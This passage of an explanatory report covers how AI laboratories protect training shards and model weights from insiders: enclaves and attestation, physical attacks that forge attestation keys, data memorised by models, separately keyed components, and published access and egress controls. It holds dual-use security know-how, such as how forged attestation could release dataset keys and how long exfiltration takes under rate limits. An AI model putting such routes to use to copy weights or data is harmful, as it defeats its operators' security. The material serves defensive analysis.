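2. An administrator starts an enclave on the training machine. As the code loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. Any change to the code changes the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement. It uses a key specific to that chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the key.
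4. Each owner, or a key server acting for them, checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the code they have approved.
5. If the two match, the owner sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
6. The program decrypts the data and trains the model. It encrypts each checkpoint before writing it to storage outside the enclave.

The owners could be separate companies, such as hospitals that want a joint model without showing each other their patients' records. They could also be teams in one laboratory.

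### CalTrain and the Graphcore design

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version. Each participant encrypts its training examples under its own key, and a single enclave on the training server receives all the keys. The program in the enclave discards any data that fails an authenticity check under a registered participant's key, then shuffles everyone's remaining examples together. The labels, which state what each example shows, reach the server unencrypted.

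CalTrain used Intel's SGX enclaves, which then had 128 megabytes of protected memory, less than two of the 67-megabyte shards in MosaicML's example. The enclaves also could not use GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Gu and colleagues therefore ran only the first layers of the model inside the enclave and the rest outside, where the server's operator could read the weights. They chose where to split the model by testing whether the intermediate results leaving the enclave still resembled the original images. Because of a licensing issue with Intel, their prototype skipped attestation, the step on which the release of keys depends.

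*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an enclave built into an AI chip, so the whole training job can run inside it. A separate security chip on the same board signs an attestation report that identifies the job's code and all the participants. Each owner checks this report before releasing a key to the security chip, which loads the keys into circuits that decrypt data on its way into the AI chip.

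The design also gives all the participants a say over checkpoints. Each one sends the security chip a random value along with its data keys, and the chip combines the values:

checkpoint key = F(value from participant 1, ..., value from participant n)

If the job stops, it can resume from a checkpoint only after all the participants agree and the chip recomputes the key. No participant can decrypt the checkpoint alone.

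The finished model has its own key, which goes only to recipients named in advance. A recipient can be another enclave that runs the model for users. If the recipient is a person, the hardware no longer protects the model. The same problem arises during training, when checkpoints are evaluated. The thousands of evaluation jobs that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance would all have to run in enclaves too, or the laboratory would have to release checkpoint keys to ordinary machines.

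Vaswani and colleagues tested their design on a development board with three image models. The largest took 3 per cent longer to train than without the protection (1,123 seconds instead of 1,089), and the smallest took 58 per cent longer. Nearly all of the extra time was spent setting up the encryption circuits, so the researchers expect the slowdown to be negligible for a model that trains for days or weeks. The prototype used only one AI chip and did not yet support securely resuming training from a checkpoint.

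### CITADEL++

An enclave keeps outsiders away from the data but doesn't restrict what the program inside does with it. In CalTrain, the participants therefore have to inspect the training code before they release their keys, which is awkward if the code is a trade secret. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes CITADEL++, which is designed to let the model's developer keep the training code secret from the data owners. The owners instead approve a layer of open-source service code that surrounds the training code and restricts what it can do.

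CITADEL++ gives each owner's dataset its own enclave. There, the training code computes gradients, which indicate how the model's weights should change in response to the data. Another enclave combines all the owners' gradients and updates the model, and a third kind coordinates the work.

A key distribution service, also in an enclave, holds the owners' keys until training starts. The owners check its attestation, then upload their keys and the agreed settings for the training session. When the training enclaves ask for keys, the service checks that they are running the right service code with the right settings, gives each enclave only the keys it needs, and then discards its own copies. The developer therefore cannot start a second session with the same data without going back to the owners, whereas a permitted account on Hadoop or S3 can have the same key unwrapped again.

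CITADEL++ runs in enclaves that protect entire virtual machines. Chen and colleagues point out that attestation for such enclaves normally covers only what is in memory at the start, typically just the firmware, so an operator could change the operating system afterwards without changing the attestation report. CITADEL++ therefore has the firmware check hashes of the operating system's core files before loading them, and it includes those hashes in what attestation covers. It also removes the means of logging in to the machine once it is running. Without steps like these, a key released to approved firmware could reach software that the key's owner had not approved.

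The service code runs the secret training code in a sandbox, a restricted process whose only network access is to the service code. Each training step runs in a new process with a clean set of files and receives only the examples for that step, so the training code has nowhere to accumulate the dataset. File keys don't contribute to this limit, because the service code can decrypt the owner's entire dataset.

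**The privacy barrier.** The training code still has to send gradients out of the sandbox, and gradients can reveal the examples behind them. CITADEL++ first limits the size of each example's gradient. The coordinating enclave then gives each owner's enclave a random mask to add. If g(i) is the gradient from owner i and m(i) is that owner's mask, then:

sent by owner i: g(i) + m(i)

combined by the model's enclave: sum of all g(i) + sum of all m(i)

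A single masked gradient looks random. When added together, the masks cancel out except for a chosen amount of noise, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. According to Chen and colleagues, this protects an owner even if the developer and all the other owners share what they know. Training stops when it has used up an agreed privacy budget, which sets a total limit on what the model may reveal about any one example.

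The more noise is added for protection, the less accurate the model becomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training works poorly for larger models unless they have already had ordinary training. In their largest test, they fine-tuned an existing 12-layer language model on news articles, a much smaller task than training a large model from scratch.

The sandbox slowed that test by 3.6 per cent. With the same number of examples per step, it slowed a small image model by 8.8 per cent and a very small one by 44.3 per cent, because the fixed work of setting up each step took up a larger share of the time. Chen and colleagues also ran the language model on a GPU enclave, which cut the time spent computing gradients by 94 per cent compared with the processor alone.

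### Who can still read the data

Suppose ten teams each own 100 of the laboratory's 1,000 shards and encrypt them under their own keys. They release the keys only to a training program they have approved, as in CalTrain, and the entire program runs in an enclave. The table shows how many shards each person could read, assuming everyone in it can copy the encrypted files and anyone with root access keeps it for the whole run.

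| Person | Ordinary training | Training in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Member of one team, with that team's key | 100 | 100 |
| Storage administrator without keys | 0 | 0 |
| Someone with root access to the training machines | 1,000 | 0 |
| Author of the training program, if nobody notices that it copies data out | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone who approves programs for all ten teams | No such role | 1,000 |
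| Someone who can forge attestation reports | No such role | 1,000 |

The large improvement is for root access. The teams also remain separate from one another, even though the job trains on all their data.

Giving every shard its own key would not change any number in the table, because each team would release all 100 of its file keys to the same program. CalTrain uses one key for each participant, and the Graphcore design uses one for each stream of data. File keys would be useful if a job needed only some of a team's shards, because the team could release only the keys to those shards.

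Security now depends mostly on the program's author and whoever approves it. If one person keeps the list of approved measurements for the entire laboratory, that person can add a program that decrypts the shards and writes them out. AWS's key administrators can similarly change their own permissions. Ten teams that each checked the program would be harder to get past, but they would have to check it again after every change, and researchers change training code all the time.

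CITADEL++ reduces this burden because the owners review the service code instead of the training code. A malicious author of the training code could copy out whole shards only if the service code had a flaw. But every owner's enclave runs the same service code, so one flaw could expose all ten datasets.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker. On the Graphcore board, the security chip generates its own secret when it first starts, and the manufacturer never learns it. Graphcore would still issue the certificates that identify genuine boards and sign the firmware that runs on them. Vaswani and colleagues note that malicious firmware could impersonate another version, and that the main defence is the need for Graphcore's signature. Whoever controls the signing key therefore has about as much power as the holder of the last key in a key server's chain.

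Enclaves protect the data only while the model trains. Someone who receives the finished model may be able to recover some of the training data from it, even without the keys to the shards.

### Large models on GPU enclaves

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can work as enclaves when paired with an enclave on the machine's main processor. Training a large model takes many GPUs, which constantly exchange gradients. The links between them are outside the protected chips, so the GPUs must encrypt everything they send and decrypt what they receive.

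Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, examined what this costs with a common method, in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. If n GPUs combine their gradients k times in each training step, the number of times each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt is:

operations per step = 4 × k × (n − 1)

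With four GPUs, a small image model that combined gradients 5 times per step needed 60 operations. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, combined them 142 times and needed 1,704. Software normally splits gradients into many small pieces so that it can send some while computing others, but in an enclave each piece adds time. Lee and colleagues saved most of that time by sending fewer, larger pieces.

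They had to imitate the encryption between GPUs with their own software, because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for training on several GPU enclaves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the actual encryption on a machine with eight newer GPUs and found a much smaller slowdown.

| Training job | Number of GPUs | Time compared with ordinary training |
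|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six models | 4 | 8.7 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | 4 | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL with larger pieces | 4 | 3.0 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of itself at a time | 8 | 1.11 times |

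The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the models, hardware and ways of dividing the work differ. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that would benefit from low figures. But they ran each job with and without protection on the same machine, and measurements on real hardware are better evidence than measurements on an imitation. A slowdown of 11 to 13 per cent would be expensive for a laboratory that spends heavily on training, but not prohibitively so.

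Neither study covers training across many machines, which the largest models require. A GPU can normally send data straight to a GPU in another machine. Asad and Grunseid explain that enclave mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. They did not measure how much time this adds. A new standard for connecting devices to enclaves may allow direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support the standard.

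Training inside enclaves raises problems besides speed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, April 2025) describes enclaves as a way to protect a model's weights from attackers or insiders who have got past other defences. In principle, a laboratory could use them for pre-training (the first stage of training), post-training (later adjustments) and inference (running the finished model for users). Google DeepMind considers inference the easier place to start, because a laboratory would have to rebuild more of its systems to train models in enclaves, and its engineers would have more trouble finding faults and running the training.

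The measurements on NVIDIA's hardware show why debugging is harder in enclave mode. The tools that record a GPU's activity in detail turn off in this mode because their records could leak protected data. Precise timers are restricted for a similar reason. An engineer searching a job's memory for a fault needs the same access as an insider looking for data to copy, so it is hard to block the insider without hindering the engineer.

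More than a year later, enclaves for training were still mostly a plan. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranks what the field should do next with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, places enclaves and related protections fourth in importance. According to the paper, current efforts focus mainly on inference, including joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI and by Amazon and Anthropic. It lists secure pre-training and fine-tuning among the projects that others could take up, along with practical obstacles such as managing keys at large scale and investigating an incident when nobody can look inside the enclave.

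One reason for starting with inference may be that enclaves can run it with little slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that enclaves slowed inference by only about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, although standard software could be 30 to 40 per cent slower. Inference enclaves can keep a finished model's weights from the administrators of the machines that serve it, but they don't protect the training shards or the checkpoints saved during training.

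### Physical attacks

CalTrain, CITADEL++ and the Graphcore design all assume that nobody can extract secrets from the protected chips. In 2025, several research groups showed that this assumption can fail if an attacker has physical access to the server.

Two of the attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on an older generation of Intel server processors. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that also works on newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret keys from both Intel and AMD enclaves. In some cases, these included the keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines.

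A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak of one job's data. A key server relies solely on the signed report to identify what a distant machine is running. Someone who can forge that report can present an ordinary computer as an enclave running approved code, and the server may then send it the keys to every dataset in the job. TEE.fail also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine NVIDIA's GPU enclaves by letting an attacker run AI jobs without the protection their owners expected.

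Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for these physical attacks, according to SC Media. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, meaning its enclaves were never supposed to withstand them.

The attacks add little to the risk from most insiders. A researcher or administrator who works remotely cannot carry them out, even with root access. TEE.fail, for example, requires attaching a device to the machine, according to SecurityWeek. The main risk comes from people who can open a server, such as data-centre technicians, or get one out of the building.

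When a laboratory rents its machines, the technicians who handle them work for another company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on cryptography and AI, describes the enclaves that cloud companies sell as essentially joint products of hardware makers and cloud operators. The customer has to trust the hardware maker to make a sound chip and the cloud operator to keep attackers away from it. A laboratory with its own data centre has to guard the machines itself, and its insiders include the technicians.

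## What a trained model reveals about the files it learned from

Enclaves can keep 1,000 shards secret throughout training, but the resulting checkpoint may still contain some of their text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions on examples from the shards. Each adjustment normally changes weights throughout the model, and the next examples change the same weights again. No part of the checkpoint therefore belongs to a single shard, so there is no part for that shard's file key to protect. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, note that ordinary training has no mechanism for tracking or controlling how particular data influence the weights.

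How much an insider could recover from the checkpoint alone varies enormously from one text to another.

### Memorised books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have trained on. They picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and some whose authors were suing Meta.

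Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens starting at every tenth character of each book. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

probability of the continuation = probability of token 51 × probability of token 52 × ... × probability of token 100

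The product of 50 such probabilities is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the product would be only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a continuation as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training ended, and the only passages that met this threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations.

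Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (weights), had memorised about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but the amount varied widely between books. The memorised passages covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, but less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*.

Models also differ. The table shows, for three models that had trained on the same two books, the share of each book that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent.

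| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Larger models generally memorised more, as did newer versions of Llama, so a leading laboratory's checkpoints might contain more memorised text than these figures suggest. Popular books were often memorised the most, probably in part because other websites and documents repeat their text.

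These tests measure what the weights contain, which is more than an insider could easily extract. The researchers prompted the models with real passages, which an insider without access to the shards would not have. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody would realistically copy a whole book this way, since they would need at least half of it to begin with. With *Harry Potter*, however, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book from only its opening words. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

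### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) looks for an upper limit on how much a model can memorise. It measures memorisation by compression, since someone who has the model can encode a memorised text in fewer bits than someone without it.

bits memorised = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

With ordinary text, some of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language. To exclude this, the researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random tokens with no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most 25.1 million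 bits, or about 35,700 sequences.

Morris and colleagues mention a modern model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token, compared with 11 bits for each random token in the experiment. Such a model can't have memorised more than a small fraction of its training data.

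A small fraction can still be a lot of text. If a model divided 3.6 gigabytes of capacity equally among 1,000 shards, each shard would get 3.6 megabytes, enough for 13 books as long as *The Great Gatsby*. Models divide their capacity unequally, as the results for books show, and use much of it for general patterns.

The 3.6-bit figure depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts published estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set-up. At that rate, the same model could store 0.8 gigabytes.

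Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. With enough data, the models reproduced passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. This suggests a laboratory can reduce leakage by removing duplicates from its shards, although their largest models were far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B.

Finding out whether a text was in the training data can be easier than recovering it. In one case, the researchers could tell training texts from other texts with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guesswork, even though the model reproduced none of the texts. An insider might therefore confirm that a laboratory had used a particular document without being able to read its shard. Confirming this also gets harder as the dataset grows, and the researchers predict that their test would fail for the average text in most modern models.

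### Measurements from 2026

Tests that require an exact match miss copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. Including them raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent for OLMo 2 32B, an open model.

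Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied conditions closer to those of an insider without the shards. They used three models whose developers have published all the training data, so they could check every output against the full dataset. For the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, that meant searching about 6 trillion tokens.

When the prompt was the beginning of a training document, between 0.14 and 0.52 per cent of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and appeared word for word in the training data. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence that was not in the training data, the share was at most 0.03 per cent. These figures count only outputs that matched in full, but looser measures also showed much less copying with ordinary sentences.

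The models copied more when they had little or no input to respond to. In three of four combinations of model and dataset, they then reproduced about as much training text as when the researchers gave them the beginnings of real text, or more. Most of the copied text was duplicated licences, code and templates, which would be of little use to a thief.

Data from the later stages of training may be more exposed. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports recovering significant amounts of post-training data, which developers use to improve reasoning and safety, among other things. The researchers counted a text as recovered if it was close in meaning to the original, and they estimate that approximate text matching would have found at most a tenth as much. Another model trained on the recovered data regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A laboratory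 may have put a lot of work into these datasets, so even an inexact copy could be valuable.

A laboratory cannot reliably tell in advance which shards will leak. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, nobody has yet found a good way to predict which sequences a large model will memorise. Repetition and timing both affect memorisation, and models seem to absorb sequences most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training. The safest assumption is that a person who can read a checkpoint might recover something from any shard, though probably very little from most.

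### FlexOlmo: separate components for separate datasets

Some researchers have tried to keep datasets apart inside the model. The most direct method is to train a separate model for each level of access, but *DOMBA* notes that each model then has less data to learn from and may be less useful.

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), instead gives each dataset its own component of a shared model. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model in which some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token and combines their results:

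output = sum over the chosen experts of (router's weight for the expert × expert's output)

Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data, so an expert does not correspond to a dataset. Shi and colleagues train them separately:

1. They train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Every data owner gets a copy.
2. Each owner adds an expert that starts out identical to the public one, and trains it on their own data. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router when to use the expert. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen.
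3. The owners hand over their experts and router numbers, but not their data. Ai2's method then joins the experts to the public model without further training on the private data.

The frozen public model keeps the experts compatible with one another. Without this training method, the combined model's average score was 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

The shared weights stay fixed after the first step, so deleting a dataset's expert and the matching router numbers removes that dataset's influence. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but left its performance on unrelated tasks about the same.

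The FlexOlmo paper compares its model with mixtures of experts trained on all the data together, to measure how much training on the datasets separately reduces quality. The test used public text and three simulated private datasets: mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing budget but half the data | 46.3 |
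| Joint training, all the data and twice the computing budget | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points below the best jointly trained model, but part of that gap may come from the different amounts of computing they used. A larger version with seven private datasets scored 52.4 on a wider set of tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Experts also increase the computing needed to run a model. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

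Each expert can still memorise its own dataset. Shi and colleagues tried to recover 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, which they expected to leak most because the expert had trained on it three times. They counted a document as recovered if any of ten attempts produced text at least 90 per cent similar to the original.

| Model | Documents recovered |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
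| Ordinary model further trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The 0.1 per cent shows that a model can occasionally complete a predictable document it has never seen. The other two figures are low but would still amount to 160 and 70 documents out of 10,000. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which, like the noise in CITADEL++, limits how much any one example can affect the weights.

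The router numbers may also reveal something about the owner's documents, because each list starts as an average of numerical descriptions of them. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, criticises FlexOlmo for sharing this average. The average describes the dataset as a whole, so it is a much smaller leak than the text of a document, and later training alters it.

### Permissioned LLMs: tying components to access rights

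FlexOlmo lets an organisation include or leave out a dataset. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) make that choice separately for each user and test whether the separation works. They divide an organisation's data into security domains, each containing records that require the same access rights. Training on a domain's data changes only that domain's adapter. When a user sends a question, the surrounding system checks which domains the user may access and activates the matching adapter.

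They measure the separation in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The **Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI)** measures how well an auditor can use the model's outputs to tell the active domain's training data from another domain's. In its main version, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.
- The **Utility Gap Index (UGI)** measures how much the quality of answers about a domain changes when another domain's adapter is active instead.

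The researchers tested adapters for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on five datasets. With one active domain, the DDI for Llama was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four datasets. On the fifth, a set of medical questions, it ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, depending on the test. The UGI reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but was close to zero on the medical questions. The researchers had used software to sort the medical questions into domains, and these domains were too similar for a change of adapter to make much difference.

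A low UGI therefore doesn't prove that data have leaked between domains. A high DDI is good evidence that the system is using the right adapter, but it also shows that each adapter carries clear traces of its training data, which someone who obtained the adapter could look for.

Separation has greater drawbacks when a user is allowed to access several domains. The table shows three ways of handling this, with results for Llama on SimpleQA when the user has access to two domains.

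| Method | How it combines domains | UGI, measured by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs both adapters and averages their effects | 0.20 |
| Merge | Combines the adapters' weights into one adapter beforehand | 0.18 |
| Union | Trains a new adapter on both domains' data | 0.59 |

The first two scores are low because the adapters interfere with each other and the answers get worse. With more than two domains, Activate's performance collapsed and Merge's declined steadily. Union kept working beyond four domains, but it needs an adapter for every combination of domains that some user may access. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, although a real organisation would probably use far fewer.

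*PermDoRA* (2026) later reported much weaker results, with an average DDI of 0.65 and a UGI of 0.12 for three SimpleQA domains on a Llama model. Its adapters answered only about 16 per cent of the art questions correctly, so the scores may be low because the adapters had learned little, rather than because users could reach the wrong data. Even so, the scores show that good results in one set-up may not carry over to another.

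The separation between domains in *Permissioned LLMs* depends on the system that checks users' rights. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that users can't tamper with this check, and say that anyone able to do so would gain access to any domain. Their design does not address an insider who copies the adapter files and runs them elsewhere.

A key can also control how a system handles a request. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a user's request includes a key that selects an adapter, and a request with a wrong or missing key goes to an adapter designed to leak less personal information. The key doesn't decrypt the adapter, so it would not by itself stop someone who had the files.

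*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a way to put public and private abilities in one checkpoint. The key is a list of model parts to swap, and the private abilities work properly only after the swaps. The key can be thousands of times smaller than an adapter for the same purpose, so it is easy to distribute but also easy for an insider to take.

### Keys for components and keys for 64 files

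File keys could protect separately trained components against an insider who copies them from storage. The designs by Shi and colleagues and by Jayaraman and colleagues both produce parts that a laboratory could save in separate files, though neither group tested encrypted components.

Suppose the laboratory trains a base model only on public data. It then trains ten components, each on a different 100 of its 1,000 private shards, and gives each component its own file key. The table compares this setup with an ordinary checkpoint trained on the same private shards and split into 64 files.

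| What the insider can decrypt | Can they run a model? | Private shards that influenced the weights they have |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 64 ordinary files | Normally not | 1,000 |
| All 64 ordinary files | Yes | 1,000 |
| Base model only | Yes | 0 |
| Base model and one component | Yes | 100 |
| Base model and all ten components | Yes | 1,000 |

The last column is an upper limit on the number of shards that could leak, because most of their text will not be recoverable. With separate components, a researcher allowed to use only one can't recover anything from the other 900 shards, however skilfully they examine the weights. A program that runs the complete model would still need every component's key.

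Each component needs about as much protection as the data it was trained on. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for small adapters on one model, so an adapter with 10 million parameters might memorize 2.5 megabytes of data. Putting the data in a separate component may make it easier to recover. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) compared a separate memory component with an ordinary model given the same additional training on biological data. The component reproduced the next 16 tokens in 49.7 per cent of 1,024 training examples, compared with 42.4 per cent for the ordinary model.

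Separate components would also help when a laboratory has to stop using a dataset. If the laboratory deletes every copy of a shard's file key, nobody can decrypt the stored shard, but an ordinary checkpoint still contains whatever the model memorised from that shard. With separate components, the laboratory could also delete the component trained on the shard, or retrain it without the shard, and leave the others unchanged.

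Splitting an ordinary checkpoint into 64 files does not separate what the model learned from each data shard, because the split follows the layout of the model or the machines that trained it. One file might contain early layers and another later ones, but every data shard helped set the weights in both. Sorting the weights into different files after training would not fix this. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general abilities this way without making the model worse.

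A laboratory would have to save each of a model's separate components in its own files for per-file keys to control access to them separately. If each machine instead writes whatever weights it holds, as in PyTorch's format for large checkpoints, one file may contain parts of several components, and anyone with that file's key could read all those parts.

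## What AI laboratories have published about insider access

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they protect model weights from theft. Neither company describes giving each shard or checkpoint its own key. They write mostly about who may use the weights, for how long, and how much data can leave their networks.

OpenAI and Anthropic may still use per-file keys without saying so. OpenAI withholds the details of how it detects intruders, and Anthropic redacts passages that might help an attacker. A laboratory may also have file keys without having chosen them. Google Cloud, for example, encrypts every stored chunk of data under a separate key by default, so a customer would have no particular reason to mention it.

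### What they say about keys

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says that the company built its research systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses key servers there to store credentials and other secrets, such as the login details of accounts that programs use. Only people and programs with authorised roles can retrieve or change these secrets. OpenAI does not say whether the same servers hold the parent keys for its datasets or checkpoints.

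The login details of a training job's account need at least as much protection as the file keys, because someone who has those details, as in the S3 example, does not need to steal any keys.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions encryption only briefly, in a list of network security measures. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The security protections focus on model weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic says its wider security programme also covers customer data and other intellectual property, but gives few details.

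### Two-party authorisation

Both laboratories require someone else to approve an employee's access to model weights. OpenAI's employees request access through an internal service called AccessManager, which sends each request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to storage containing model weights requires approval from several parties and expires unless the employee renews it. In 2024, AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles, so employees would rely less on broad ones.

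At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in but does not encrypt files. The employee also has to give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

A key server will unwrap file keys for any account that has permission, so a thief who takes over such an account can get them. Two-party authorisation reduces the time during which each account has permission. Suppose 20 researchers each need to load the checkpoint for four hours a week. If they all have permanent permission, their accounts are exposed for a total of 20 × 168 = 3,360 hours a week. If permission lasts only for the four hours, the total is 80 hours, or about 98 per cent less.

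During those four hours, though, the researcher can read all 64 files, and any copy they save will remain after the permission expires. A malicious researcher may also have a legitimate reason to open the checkpoint, in which case the approver has no grounds to refuse.

An approval can also cover more than the person needs. OpenAI describes approvals for storage accounts that contain weights, and a storage account on Azure can hold many files. If an account held ten checkpoints of 64 files each, a single approval might give access to all 640 files. A separate parent key for each checkpoint could limit the approval to 64 files, but separate file keys below that parent would not limit it further.

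Programs are harder to fit into this system than people. Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 checkpoint conversions for evaluation at ByteDance, or about 109 a day, and few laboratories would want a person to approve each one. Automated jobs therefore tend to need standing access, meaning permission that does not expire, and an insider who controls such a job can use its access without asking anyone for approval.

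In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that a security drive it began in April 2026 reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It does not say how many still have that access. The drive took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

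### Limits on outgoing data

A large model takes up so much space that limiting how fast data can leave a laboratory's computers makes the model slow to steal. Anthropic sets such limits on the computing environments where it keeps weights, and its security systems can block traffic that looks like an attempt to copy them. The company considers this control more experimental than its others, most of which follow common practice elsewhere. In May 2025 it called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for an intruder to copy a model unnoticed.

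The minimum time a thief needs is:

time = size of the files ÷ permitted rate

Anthropic does not publish its limits, so the two rates in the table are illustrative. The 2-terabyte checkpoint represents the "multi-terabyte" weights that Anthropic mentions in its February 2026 Risk Report. The shards are the same size as those in MosaicML's example, and the adapter has 10 million parameters stored as 16-bit numbers.

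| What the insider copies | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,064 file keys | 34 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second |
| One adapter | 20 megabytes | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One shard | 67 megabytes | 67 seconds | 7 seconds |
| As much data as the Capital One intruder took | 30 gigabytes | 8 hours | 50 minutes |
| All 1,000 shards | 67 gigabytes | 19 hours | 1.9 hours |
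| A 2-terabyte checkpoint | 2,000 gigabytes | 23 days | 2.3 days |

Limits on outgoing data help where file keys are weakest. Someone with root access can copy decrypted weights from the memory of the machine that runs the model, but still has to get them out of the building or across the network. The limits slow the network route however the thief got the decrypted weights.

The limit protects small, valuable datasets much less. Post-training data may represent months of work and still fit in a few gigabytes, and copying up to 3.6 gigabytes would take no more than an hour even at the lower rate. An insider could send out all the file keys almost instantly, but would also need the encrypted files. The limit would slow the copying of those files unless another copy existed somewhere with weaker controls.

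Restricting where data can go is more useful for small files. OpenAI's research environment blocks connections to internet addresses that aren't on an approved list. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. An insider must then find a permitted connection to send out even a small amount of data. Neither kind of network control stops someone from walking out with a disk, but encryption protects the files on it as long as the keys are elsewhere.

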